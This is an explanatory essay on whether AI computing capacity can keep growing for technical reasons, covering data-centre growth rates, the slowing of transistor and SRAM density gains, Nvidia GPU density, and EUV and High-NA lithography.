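# Whether AI Compute Can Keep Growing on Technical Grounds

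## What it means for AI compute to keep growing

AI compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to train and run artificial intelligence models. It has grown many times over in the past decade. Each chip does more arithmetic per second, largely because manufacturers pack its electronic switches more densely. Companies also join more chips together in one installation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of such installations from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

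Both kinds of growth face technical limits. A switch cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of, chips turn electricity into heat that must be removed, and signals take time to travel between distant machines. How close these limits are depends on what one expects to keep growing, and for how long.

### From the transistor to the training run

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage on one terminal turns a current between two others on or off. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that add and multiply binary numbers. Factories make the transistors on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. A large modern die has tens of billions of transistors. One or more dies go into a package, often with memory beside them, and people usually call the package a chip.

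An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. It has thousands of multipliers working at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few varied instructions at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job.

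The largest single computing jobs are training runs, which set the values of the billions of adjustable numbers that make up an AI model. The cluster processes a batch of data, calculates how each number should change to reduce the model's errors, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A training run's total computation is measured in FLOP, and a cluster's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

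### The compute of one run

Four factors give the total:

compute of a run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the rate it would reach if its multipliers were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves, and it falls short of 100% because chips wait for data, wait for one another and break down. For example, Nvidia's H100 GPU has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform 10⁵ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

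Two of the factors, utilisation and the length of the training run, have limited room to grow. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a developer who starts from 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Extending the run from 100 days to a year gains another factor of 3.65, but a run much longer than that would probably finish after one started later on better chips. Together, these gains would multiply compute by about nine, which is less than two years of growth at the rate of the largest sites. Any further growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

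Sites hold different chips, so their capacity is usually compared in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* counts 58,300 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at a Meta site in Aiken as 147,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2.5 each. Because the unit measures capacity, an owner can double a site's total by replacing old chips with the same number of newer ones.

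The H100 equivalent also measures only theoretical peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a measure of the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running trained models on long tasks with many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Growth in useful work therefore might not slow even if growth in H100 equivalents did.

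### Setting money aside

Suppose that buyers can pay any price and want every chip that anyone can make. This is a large assumption, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $31.2 billion as of November 2026, and describes yearly capital spending on AI as already close to $1 trillion. But it separates the obstacles that money can remove from those it can't, which ordinary forecasts combine. Expensive electricity would no longer limit growth, while chips that melt and machines that nobody knows how to build still would. Construction time would also limit growth, because a factory takes years to build whoever pays for it.

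The supposition also changes how to read past growth. Companies built what they were willing to pay for, so the record shows how much growth was technically possible at a minimum, but not where the limit lies. If growth slows, the cause may be finance or demand. If it holds steady, the technical limit was higher than the sites built so far had reached, by an unknown margin.

### One run, one site, the world's stock

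"AI compute" can mean the compute used in one training run, the capacity of one site, or the total capacity of the world's AI chips. These have different limits and can grow at different rates.

Epoch AI defines a site as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or operator. The buildings don't have to share a network. If the owner divides a site among many jobs, the largest training run there uses only part of the site's compute. A run can also be larger than any one site if a developer links several campuses. Epoch AI calls this uncommon, though developers have done it below the largest scale. Even with a million chips available, one run may not be able to use them all well, because training can be split into parallel pieces only up to a point.

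The world's stock of AI chips is far larger than any single site's. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute that year, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs could therefore grow for a while by taking a bigger share, even if nobody made another chip.

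### How fast sites and chip sales are growing

Epoch AI has fitted growth rates to the largest site and to chip sales. Site power in these figures means IT power, which is the capacity available to chips, servers and networking, excluding cooling.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Factor per year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 3.3 | Records from August 2024 to May 2026 |
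| IT power of the largest site | 10 months | 2.3 | Six records, August 2024 to June 2026 |
| Computing capacity of chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5 | Sales since 2024 |

The last row covers new chips, not the total stock. But if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and chips less than a year old will make up 60% of all those ever sold. Growth has slowed since 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions were growing roughly six times a year as Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT. There are hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge.

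The largest AI site is thus growing faster than the total stock of AI chips, which cannot last. In March 2026 the largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, had about 690,000 H100 equivalents, or 3.4% of all those sold by the end of 2025. If the largest site kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and the stock by 2.5, the site's share would rise by about a third every year, and after about twelve years one site would hold every AI chip in existence. Well before then, the largest site's growth has to slow to the rate of the stock, regardless of how large a site engineers can build.

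Which site is largest depends on the date. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts (MW) and Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, second with 946 MW. Epoch AI bases these rankings on its *AI data centers* database. The ranking from the newest version, dated 23 November, places Colossus 2 first in both power and computing capacity. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

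| Site | Owner | Thousand H100 equivalents | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475 | 1,246 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019 | 824 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818 | 1,037 | 789 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770 | 676 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769 | 636 | 1,209 |

Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates that Colossus 2 has only 1.2 times as much power as New Carlisle, so the order of those two is uncertain. The growth trend is more certain. The line that Epoch fitted in June, extended to late November 2026, reaches about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, which is almost exactly what Colossus 2 has now.

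The next two years look less regular. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the opening of two very large sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, would bring growth back to the trend. But at the end of October, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100 equivalents to 2.25 million, roughly half the trend value for the planned opening date. Epoch AI also found that the three record sites projected for 2028 would each have about half the power that the trend predicts.

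I would be wrong to call this a technical limit on such evidence.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so construction may not have started yet on some of the sites that will set records in late 2028.

### How much of the growth is power

A site's capacity is its power multiplied by its computing per watt. If capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, computing per watt must grow by a factor of 3.3 / 2.3, or about 1.4. Capacity then doubles about 1.7 times a year, with 1.2 of those doublings coming from power and 0.5 from computing per watt. So about 70% of the growth in the largest sites comes from drawing more electricity.

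The figure of 1.4 agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI derives most of its capacity estimates by multiplying a site's power by the efficiency of its owner's usual chips. The two fits also use small samples and cover different sites and slightly different periods. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, for example, have each held the record for computing capacity but never the record for power. When Epoch varied the data at random within their likely errors, the growth rate was between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year for capacity and between 1.5 and 2.9 for power. Those ranges overlap, so the site records alone could not rule out a year with no gain in efficiency.

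Several things contribute to the 1.4. Denser transistors use less energy per operation. Better packaging puts memory and dies closer together, which saves energy on moving data. Newer chips also have more circuitry specialised for shorter, simpler number formats, although measuring compute in fixed 8-bit units leaves out any gain from going below 8 bits. The choice of supplier also matters. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity.

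The split between power and efficiency also doesn't match the split between more chips and better chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, counts as 0.32 of an H100 and is rated at 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The H100 does 3.2 times as much arithmetic but only 1.8 times as much per watt, so part of the improvement comes from drawing more power.

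### To 2030, for decades, or for ever

"Keep growing" can mean three different things. The first is growth at today's pace for four more years, until about 2030. The largest site would then have about 120 times the computing capacity of today's largest, or about 175 million H100 equivalents, and draw 28 times as much power, about 35 gigawatts (GW). According to Epoch AI, all the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Nearly all the technology for such a site would have to be in or close to production today, so reaching this scale depends mostly on known engineering and build times.

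Present designs are a poor guide to growth over decades. Twenty years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply the world's stock of AI compute by about 90 million. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, it would rise by a factor of roughly 840, and power use would have to rise by a factor of about 110,000. Starting from 30 GW, that is more than three million GW, well over a hundred times humanity's current total rate of energy use. Sustaining this pace for two decades would therefore require much faster gains in efficiency. Whether physics allows them is a separate question from whether the next few chip generations will arrive on time.

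If AI compute grew by any fixed percentage every year, it would eventually need more energy and matter than any finite supply could provide. Slower growth is less demanding. A stock of 20 million H100 equivalents that gained another 20 million every year would double in the first year and still be growing in the twentieth, but by only 5%.

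## Transistor density and how fast it has risen

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of a chip. Chipmaking machines can print a die no larger than about 800 mm², so the most direct way to fit more multipliers on a die is to pack transistors more tightly. Density rose so steadily for half a century that chipmakers planned their factories around it. People in the industry now disagree about whether the trend has ended, partly because they use "Moore's law" to mean several different trends.

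### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and price-performance

In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had doubled every year. He had only a handful of data points, but expected the trend to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law now usually means that transistor density doubles about every two years.

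Moore's law covers only the number of transistors on a chip. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power, a relationship now called Dennard scaling. If engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by a factor k, then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch k times as fast. A transistor's power is roughly its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency, so it changes by a factor of 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k². The power used per square millimetre therefore stays the same. With k = 1.4, each generation gave twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, with no extra heat per square millimetre.

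Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages stopped falling. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on increases the current it leaks when off, by about ten times for every 60 to 100 millivolts. If transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 while the voltage stays fixed, power per square millimetre doubles with a 40% faster clock and rises by 40% even with the same clock speed. Clock speeds have risen little since then, and designers have used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. That suits AI, whose arithmetic splits easily into parallel pieces. Moore's law continued because density kept rising, but the end of Dennard scaling shows that a trend based on physical shrinking can last for decades and then stop within a few years.

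Price-performance, the arithmetic a buyer gets per dollar, depends on density, but also on the price of a wafer, the seller's profit margin and the design of the chip. Performance itself can grow much faster than transistor count. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), Nvidia's Rubin GPU does five times as much 4-bit arithmetic per second as its predecessor, Blackwell. It has only 1.6 times as many transistors.

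### Why node names do not measure density

Chipmakers give each manufacturing generation, or process node, a name that looks like a length. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, for 5, 3 and 2 nanometres (nm), and its next major one A14, for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. Until the 1990s such names roughly matched a real dimension on the chip, but no features on an N3 chip are 3 nm apart. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the distance from one transistor gate to the next is about 45 nm on N3, 6 nm less than on N5.

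If node names were actual lengths, going from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply density by (3/2)², or 2.25. TSMC's own figure for N2 against N3E, the cheaper version of N3, is 1.15, according to Tom's Hardware. Going from N2 to A14 would multiply density by 2.04 if the names were lengths, but TSMC promises 1.23 for logic, the circuits that calculate, and 1.2 for a whole chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. A later node can even be less dense than an earlier one. N3E came after N3, but TSMC gave up part of N3's density gain to save money by simplifying some of the printing steps.

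The whole-chip figures also depend on the assumed mix of circuits. TSMC assumes 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as those on the chip's external connections. A chip with more memory would gain less from a node that mainly shrinks logic.

### Fifty years of doubling, and the years since

In 2021 there was a strong case that Moore's law was intact. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors on 12 mm², or roughly 190 per mm². Apple's M1 of 2020 had 16 billion on about 119 mm², or 134 million per mm². Density rose about 700,000-fold in 49 years, which is 19.4 doublings, or one every 2.5 years. The densest chips in between stayed very close to this trend, even though factories completely changed how they made transistors several times and some important machines arrived late. The pace was slower than Moore's doubling every two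 years, but it showed no sign of slowing further.

Predictions that Moore's law was about to end have repeatedly failed. The industry was already joking about them around 2000, and transistor density then rose about 300-fold in two decades. The trend must end at some point, so the next forecast could be right, but it needs better evidence than the earlier ones had.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. By then he was saying that Moore's law was dead, and he still says so. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. When Huang defended the prices of new graphics cards in September 2022, he said that wafers had become much more expensive and that chip prices were no longer falling. That claim is about price-performance, and it could be true even if density kept doubling on schedule.

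Since 2020, density has also fallen behind. The densest chips made on TSMC's 3 nm processes have about 180 million transistors per mm², only 35% more than the M1. At one doubling every 2.5 years, density should have reached four times the M1's by 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the M1 was above the trend line when it came out and density has often lagged just before a major new node. But the new node, N2, which TSMC began producing in volume in late 2025, doesn't close the gap. Multiplying the 1.35× gain since the M1 by TSMC's figures of 1.15× for N2 and 1.2× for A14, planned for 2028, gives about 1.9× over the eight years from 2020 to 2028, compared with about 9× on the old trend. That implies a doubling time of about nine years, though the estimate is rough because it combines measurements of real chips with TSMC's figures for an assumed mix of circuits.

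In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, the analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl" and that huge research efforts now bring small gains. Weak demand can't be the reason, because the industry is in the largest boom it has had.

The industry has also pushed back its own forecast. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) forecasts the dimensions of future chips. One is the half-pitch, which is half the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring wires where they are packed most closely. The 2021 roadmap forecast a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2028, and implied a density of about a billion transistors per mm², some 20 times that of GPUs at the time. The current roadmap forecasts 8 nm in 2033 and 7 nm in 2034.

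According to the roadmap, engineers need finer wires less urgently because they have found other ways to save area. For example, moving the power wires to the back of the chip makes room on the front without shrinking anything. Chipmakers similarly put off extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer patterns, for years by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, and density kept rising. This time density has not kept up, so the substitutes have replaced only part of what finer wires would have given. The delay shows that reaching 8 nm is hard enough for manufacturers to try almost everything else first, but not that it is impossible.

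### Why logic, memory and wires shrink at different rates

Designers build logic from small standard circuits, called cells, which they place in rows. A cell's width depends on the distance between gates, and its height depends on how many wires must run across it. If engineers redesign a cell to need fewer wires, it gets smaller even if the wires don't shrink. The industry calls this design-technology co-optimisation, and much of the recent gain in logic density has come from it.

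SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, has less room to shrink. Each cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds a 0 or a 1, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. Every chip contains millions of copies of this cell, so engineers have spent decades making it as compact as they could. To make it much smaller, they have to shrink or rearrange the transistors themselves.

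Smaller transistors also differ more from one another, because a difference of a few atoms has a larger effect. The random variation in the voltage at which they turn on is inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so halving the area increases the variation by 41%. If the transistors in a cell differ too much, the cell can lose its bit or fail to accept a new one. The H100's second-level cache, a large shared block of SRAM, holds 50 megabytes and so has about 400 million cells. Even a failure rate of one in a million would leave 400 bad cells. Designers include some spare cells to replace bad ones, but all the other cells have to work.

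Wires get worse as they shrink. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. Halving the width and height of a wire that crosses the whole chip quadruples its resistance, so signals take about four times as long to get through. Below a width of about 40 nm, electrons in copper also scatter off the wire's surfaces, and the lining that keeps the copper in place takes up a growing share of the width. Chipmakers therefore keep the long-distance wires thick and make only the short ones fine. Analog circuits barely shrink, because they must handle voltages and currents set by outside connections.

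### How far SRAM has fallen behind

TSMC's densest SRAM cell has occupied about 0.021 square micrometres (µm²) since N5 entered production in 2020, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). The next table gives the cell area and the density of complete memory blocks in megabits (Mb) per mm².

| Node | Cell area (µm²) | SRAM density (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | about 0.02 | 33.55 |
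| N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | below 0.017 | about 47, if blocks shrink as much as cells |

The densities for N3 and N3E come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. For the N2 cell area, TSMC's *Memory* gives 0.021 µm², which is a better figure than the 0.0175 µm² in the Tom's Hardware article because it describes the company's own finished design. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports that Intel's 18A process has the same cell area as N2 and the same density, 38.1 Mb/mm².

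N2 thus holds more memory per square millimetre than N3E with cells of the same size, because the circuits that select, read and write the cells take up less of the space. LaPedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that N2's transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, which lets twice as many cells share one read-write wire. The same number of cells therefore needs fewer supporting circuits. Further gains of this kind are limited, because the cells already fill roughly four-fifths of an N2 block, up from two-thirds in N3E. A block containing nothing but 0.021 µm² cells would hold about 48 Mb/mm², so removing every supporting circuit would raise density by at most a quarter.

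Further progress therefore needs a smaller SRAM cell, and A14 should have one. TSMC will present the process at a conference in San Francisco on 12 December 2026. Its paper gives a cell area below 0.017 µm², according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). That would be a reduction of at least 19%, the first substantial one in eight years. The effect on the whole chip can be estimated from TSMC's standard mix, if its percentages are shares of area and the analog part doesn't shrink. With logic 1.23 times as dense and SRAM 19% smaller, overall density would rise by a factor of 1.18, close to the 1.2 that TSMC states. If SRAM stayed the same size, the factor would be 1.10.

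### What slow SRAM scaling does to an AI chip

Suppose an 800 mm² chip has TSMC's mix, with 400 mm² of logic, 240 mm² of SRAM and 160 mm² of analog circuits. If logic becomes twice as dense and nothing else shrinks, doubling both the logic and the SRAM takes 400 + 480 + 160 = 1,040 mm², more than a lithography machine can print as one die. An 800 mm² chip with the same balance of logic and SRAM can fit only 1.45 times as much of each. Doubling the logic alone would fit in 800 mm², but each multiplier would have half as much fast memory.

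A chip uses SRAM to avoid fetching the same numbers repeatedly from outside memory. To multiply two large matrices, it loads a square block from each, b numbers wide, and uses every number b times before fetching the next blocks. Each block holds b² numbers, so the number of uses per fetch grows only with the square root of the SRAM. If a chip's arithmetic speed doubles and its SRAM stays the same, it must fetch data twice as fast to keep up. To keep the outside traffic constant, it would need four times as much SRAM.

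Nvidia has already let arithmetic outgrow on-chip memory. Between the A100 and the H100, peak 8-bit arithmetic throughput rose by a factor of 3.2, but the second-level cache grew only from 40 to 50 megabytes. The difference has to be made up by memory outside the chip. This is DRAM, whose density has been doubling only about once a decade, so designers have had to stack it and connect it through more wires. Chips can still do more arithmetic when SRAM scales slowly, but it is harder to keep the extra arithmetic supplied with data.

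### Density in Nvidia's GPUs

Dividing the number of transistors by the area of the dies shows how much of the growth in Nvidia's AI chips has come from density. Nvidia has published exact areas for the A100 and H100. For the B200, the table uses an assumed 800 mm² per die, which is close to the largest size that factories can print. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives about the same area per die for Rubin.

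| GPU | Year | Transistors per package (billion) | Die area (mm²) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | about 1,600 (two dies) | about 130 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | about 1,600 (two dies) | up to 210 |

The B300 is the newest Nvidia GPU in the sites Epoch AI has counted. It has 208 billion transistors, the same number as the B200, and about the same density. Nvidia's Rubin was moving into mass production in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026).

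Rubin's figure of 210 million transistors per mm² is probably too high. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* describes two further dies in the package that handle input and output, and Nvidia's total may include their transistors. If those dies added 400 mm² in total, the density would be 168 million. Large GPUs have usually been less dense than phone chips, but at 210 million Rubin would be denser than the densest phone chips of the 3 nm generation, which also suggests that the true figure is lower.

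From the A100 to the B200, density doubled while the number of transistors per package rose by a factor of 3.8. Over the six years from the A100 to Rubin, density rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, doubling every 3.6 to 4.4 years, and transistors per package rose by a factor of 6.2, doubling every 2.3 years. Transistors per package have nearly kept pace with Moore's law, but much of that growth came from putting a second large die in the package.

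Even the growth in density overstates how fast the technology is improving. In 2020 the A100 was only half as dense as Apple's M1, partly because Nvidia used an older node. Rubin is about as dense as the densest 3 nm phone chips, so Nvidia's gains came from catching up as well as from new nodes, and it has little catching up left to do. Nvidia may also find it hard to add more dies to each package. It had planned a package with four large dies, but HWCooling cites reports that it cancelled this version over technical problems, and TrendForce expects the Rubin Ultra of 2027 to stay at two.

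## How transistors are made smaller

Chipmakers form transistors in the surface of a wafer and then build a dozen or more layers of wiring above them. They can fit more transistors into each square millimetre by printing finer patterns, by reshaping the transistor so that a shorter one still switches off, by moving some of the wiring out of the way, or by designing cells that waste less space. Density has grown more slowly since 2020 despite progress on all four. Each has successor techniques. Chipmakers already use some of these to make laptop processors, but others have only worked in small laboratory circuits.

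### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Factories print each layer of a chip by lithography. A machine called a scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer. The scanner's optics project a smaller image of the pattern onto a wafer coated with resist, a film that light changes chemically. The factory washes away part of the resist, etches or deposits material through the gaps, and repeats the process dozens of times to complete the chip.

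Diffraction limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the angle of the illumination and the quality of the resist. It can't go below 0.25, even with the light tilted at the best angle. Closely spaced lines on a mask split the light into beams that spread wider as the lines get closer, and below this limit the optics can't gather the minimum of two beams needed to reproduce the lines. Factories find anything under about 0.3 difficult, and the table uses 0.3.

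| Light | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Half-pitch (nm) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 43 | In production since the 2000s |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12.3 | In production since 2019 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7.4 | In production on a few layers |
| "Hyper-NA" EUV | 13.5 | 0.75 | 5.4 | Under study |
| Shorter-wavelength light | 6.7 | 0.55 | 3.7 | In the laboratory |

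EUV lithography took decades to develop because glass and air both absorb EUV light. The machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. To make the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns them into glowing plasma. The Dutch company ASML makes the only commercial EUV machines, according to Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026).

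### Several exposures for one layer

When a factory needs lines closer together than one exposure can print, it divides them among several exposures. The simplest method is to print and etch every second line, then add the lines in between with another mask. If the second mask is misaligned by 2 nm, gaps meant to be 10 nm wide become 8 nm on one side of each line and 12 nm on the other.

Self-aligned patterning avoids this error. The factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. The spacing depends on the thickness of the film, which factories control very precisely. But the method makes only regular parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut them into useful wires.

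The resolution formula doesn't limit density directly, because chipmakers can use several exposures to print features closer together than one exposure allows. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with 193 nm light and a half-pitch of about 20 nm, less than half the smallest half-pitch a single exposure could print. Every extra exposure adds cost, time and chances for defects.

EUV machines have now reached the same point. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) describes the long-term roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers develop new methods together. On that roadmap, EUV machines with an aperture of 0.33 reduce the distance between wires (the pitch) from about 40 nm at the 7 nm generation to 21 nm at the 2 nm generation. Printing a 21 nm pitch, or a half-pitch of 10.5 nm, in one exposure would require k₁ = 10.5 × 0.33 / 13.5 = 0.26, almost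 exactly the floor. A factory needs more exposures or better optics to print anything finer.

### High-NA machines

High-NA scanners raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so one exposure can replace two or three. Light then strikes the mask at steeper angles, at which the mask's coating reflects poorly. ASML therefore shrinks the image by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. This halves the largest area the machine can print at once, from 858 mm² to 429 mm².

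That makes AI chips harder to print, since Nvidia's GPU dies are about 800 mm². The factory has to print such a die in two halves and stitch them together, or the designer has to split it into smaller dies. According to ASML (2026), Intel already offers stitching to its customers, and ASML and Intel want the industry to replace today's 6-inch masks with 6 × 12-inch ones. The larger masks would restore the full printing area, but mask makers would need new equipment to produce and inspect them.

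A wider aperture also gives a shallower image. Depth of focus is proportional to the wavelength divided by the square of the numerical aperture, so it falls to about 36% of its former value. The factory therefore needs flatter wafers and thinner resist. Smaller features also receive fewer photons. At a typical dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, about 34 EUV photons land on each square nanometre. A 12 nm square receives about 4,900 and a 7 nm square about 1,700, and the resist absorbs only some of them. With fewer photons, random variation is proportionally larger, so edges are rougher and some features fail to print. A higher dose reduces the problem, but each exposure takes longer, so the scanner prints fewer wafers per hour.

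Chips made with High-NA machines went on sale in 2026. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses the machines for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, with yields matching those of the older scanners. Intel can print the same layers on either type of machine, so these processors don't depend on High-NA. Cutress explains that Intel is using its current process, 18A, to learn how to run the High-NA machines before later processes need them.

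High-NA EUV machines are not yet as reliable as older ones. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that they were available for work 84% of the time in July 2026. ASML's target is 90% by the end of the year and 93% in the longer term. Ten systems were running at four customers by September. The newest model reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reported 175 when the first one shipped, but the two figures may assume different exposure doses.

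Intel's start matched ASML's (2024) forecast of volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026. For chips that require High-NA, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, 2026) is probably a better guide. It estimated in February that high-volume use was two to three years away.

TSMC plans its 2029 processes without High-NA, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026), and LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, gives cost as the reason. A High-NA scanner costs $380 million to $400 million, two to three times as much as an ordinary EUV machine. Cutress cites an estimate, based on work at IBM, that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one. By that estimate, High-NA saves money only where it replaces at least three ordinary exposures. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to pay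 off for most layers only around 2030. The obstacle is economic, and TSMC could start using High-NA within a few years if money were no object.

### What could follow High-NA

Factories can use multiple patterning with High-NA machines too. Two interleaved patterns could give a half-pitch of about 3.7 nm for regular lines, well below the 7 nm that the industry's roadmap forecasts for 2034. Known printing methods are thus likely to be able to print finer features than chip designers need for at least another decade.

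New optics would be much harder. A numerical aperture of 0.75 would again cut the depth of focus by almost half and need larger mirrors, and the image loses contrast when light arrives at such steep angles. Light with a wavelength of 6.7 nm would need a different source and new mirror coatings. Each photon would carry twice the energy of today's EUV photons, so the same dose would deliver half as many and random errors would get worse. Nobody has built a production scanner of either kind.

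### Keeping a short transistor switched off

A shorter transistor is useless if it can't switch off. Current in a transistor flows from a terminal called the source, through a channel, to another called the drain. The voltage on the gate raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel. If the drain is too close to the source, its electric field lowers the barrier too, and current leaks through when the gate is off. The drain's field reaches into the channel over a distance of roughly

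λ = √(r × channel thickness × insulator thickness / n)

where r is the permittivity of the channel divided by that of the insulator between it and the gate, and n is the number of sides on which the gate faces the channel. The gate must be several times longer than λ. Engineers can therefore shorten it if they make the channel thinner or wrap the gate further around it.

For a silicon channel 5 nm thick with a silicon dioxide insulator 1 nm thick, r is 3. λ is then 3.9 nm with the gate on one side, as in the flat transistors of the 2000s. It falls to 2.2 nm with the gate on three sides and 1.9 nm with the gate on four.

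In 2011 Intel adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate covering its top and both sides. TSMC used fins from its 16 nm generation through N3. Designers shrank their cells partly by removing fins, but a transistor can only have a whole number of them, so they had to stop at one. A single fin carries little current, and a taller one would carry more but is harder to etch and more likely to bend.

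Nanosheet transistors lay the channel flat again, as a stack of three or four thin sheets with the gate around each one. Covering the fourth side with the gate reduces λ by just 13%, so better control of leakage is only part of their advantage. Stacked sheets also carry more current in the same area, and designers can choose their width.

To make the sheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into narrow strips. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets hanging between supports at each end, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal. The gaps are only about 10 nm high, so the factory has to deposit these materials almost one layer of atoms at a time. It must also dissolve all of the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon.

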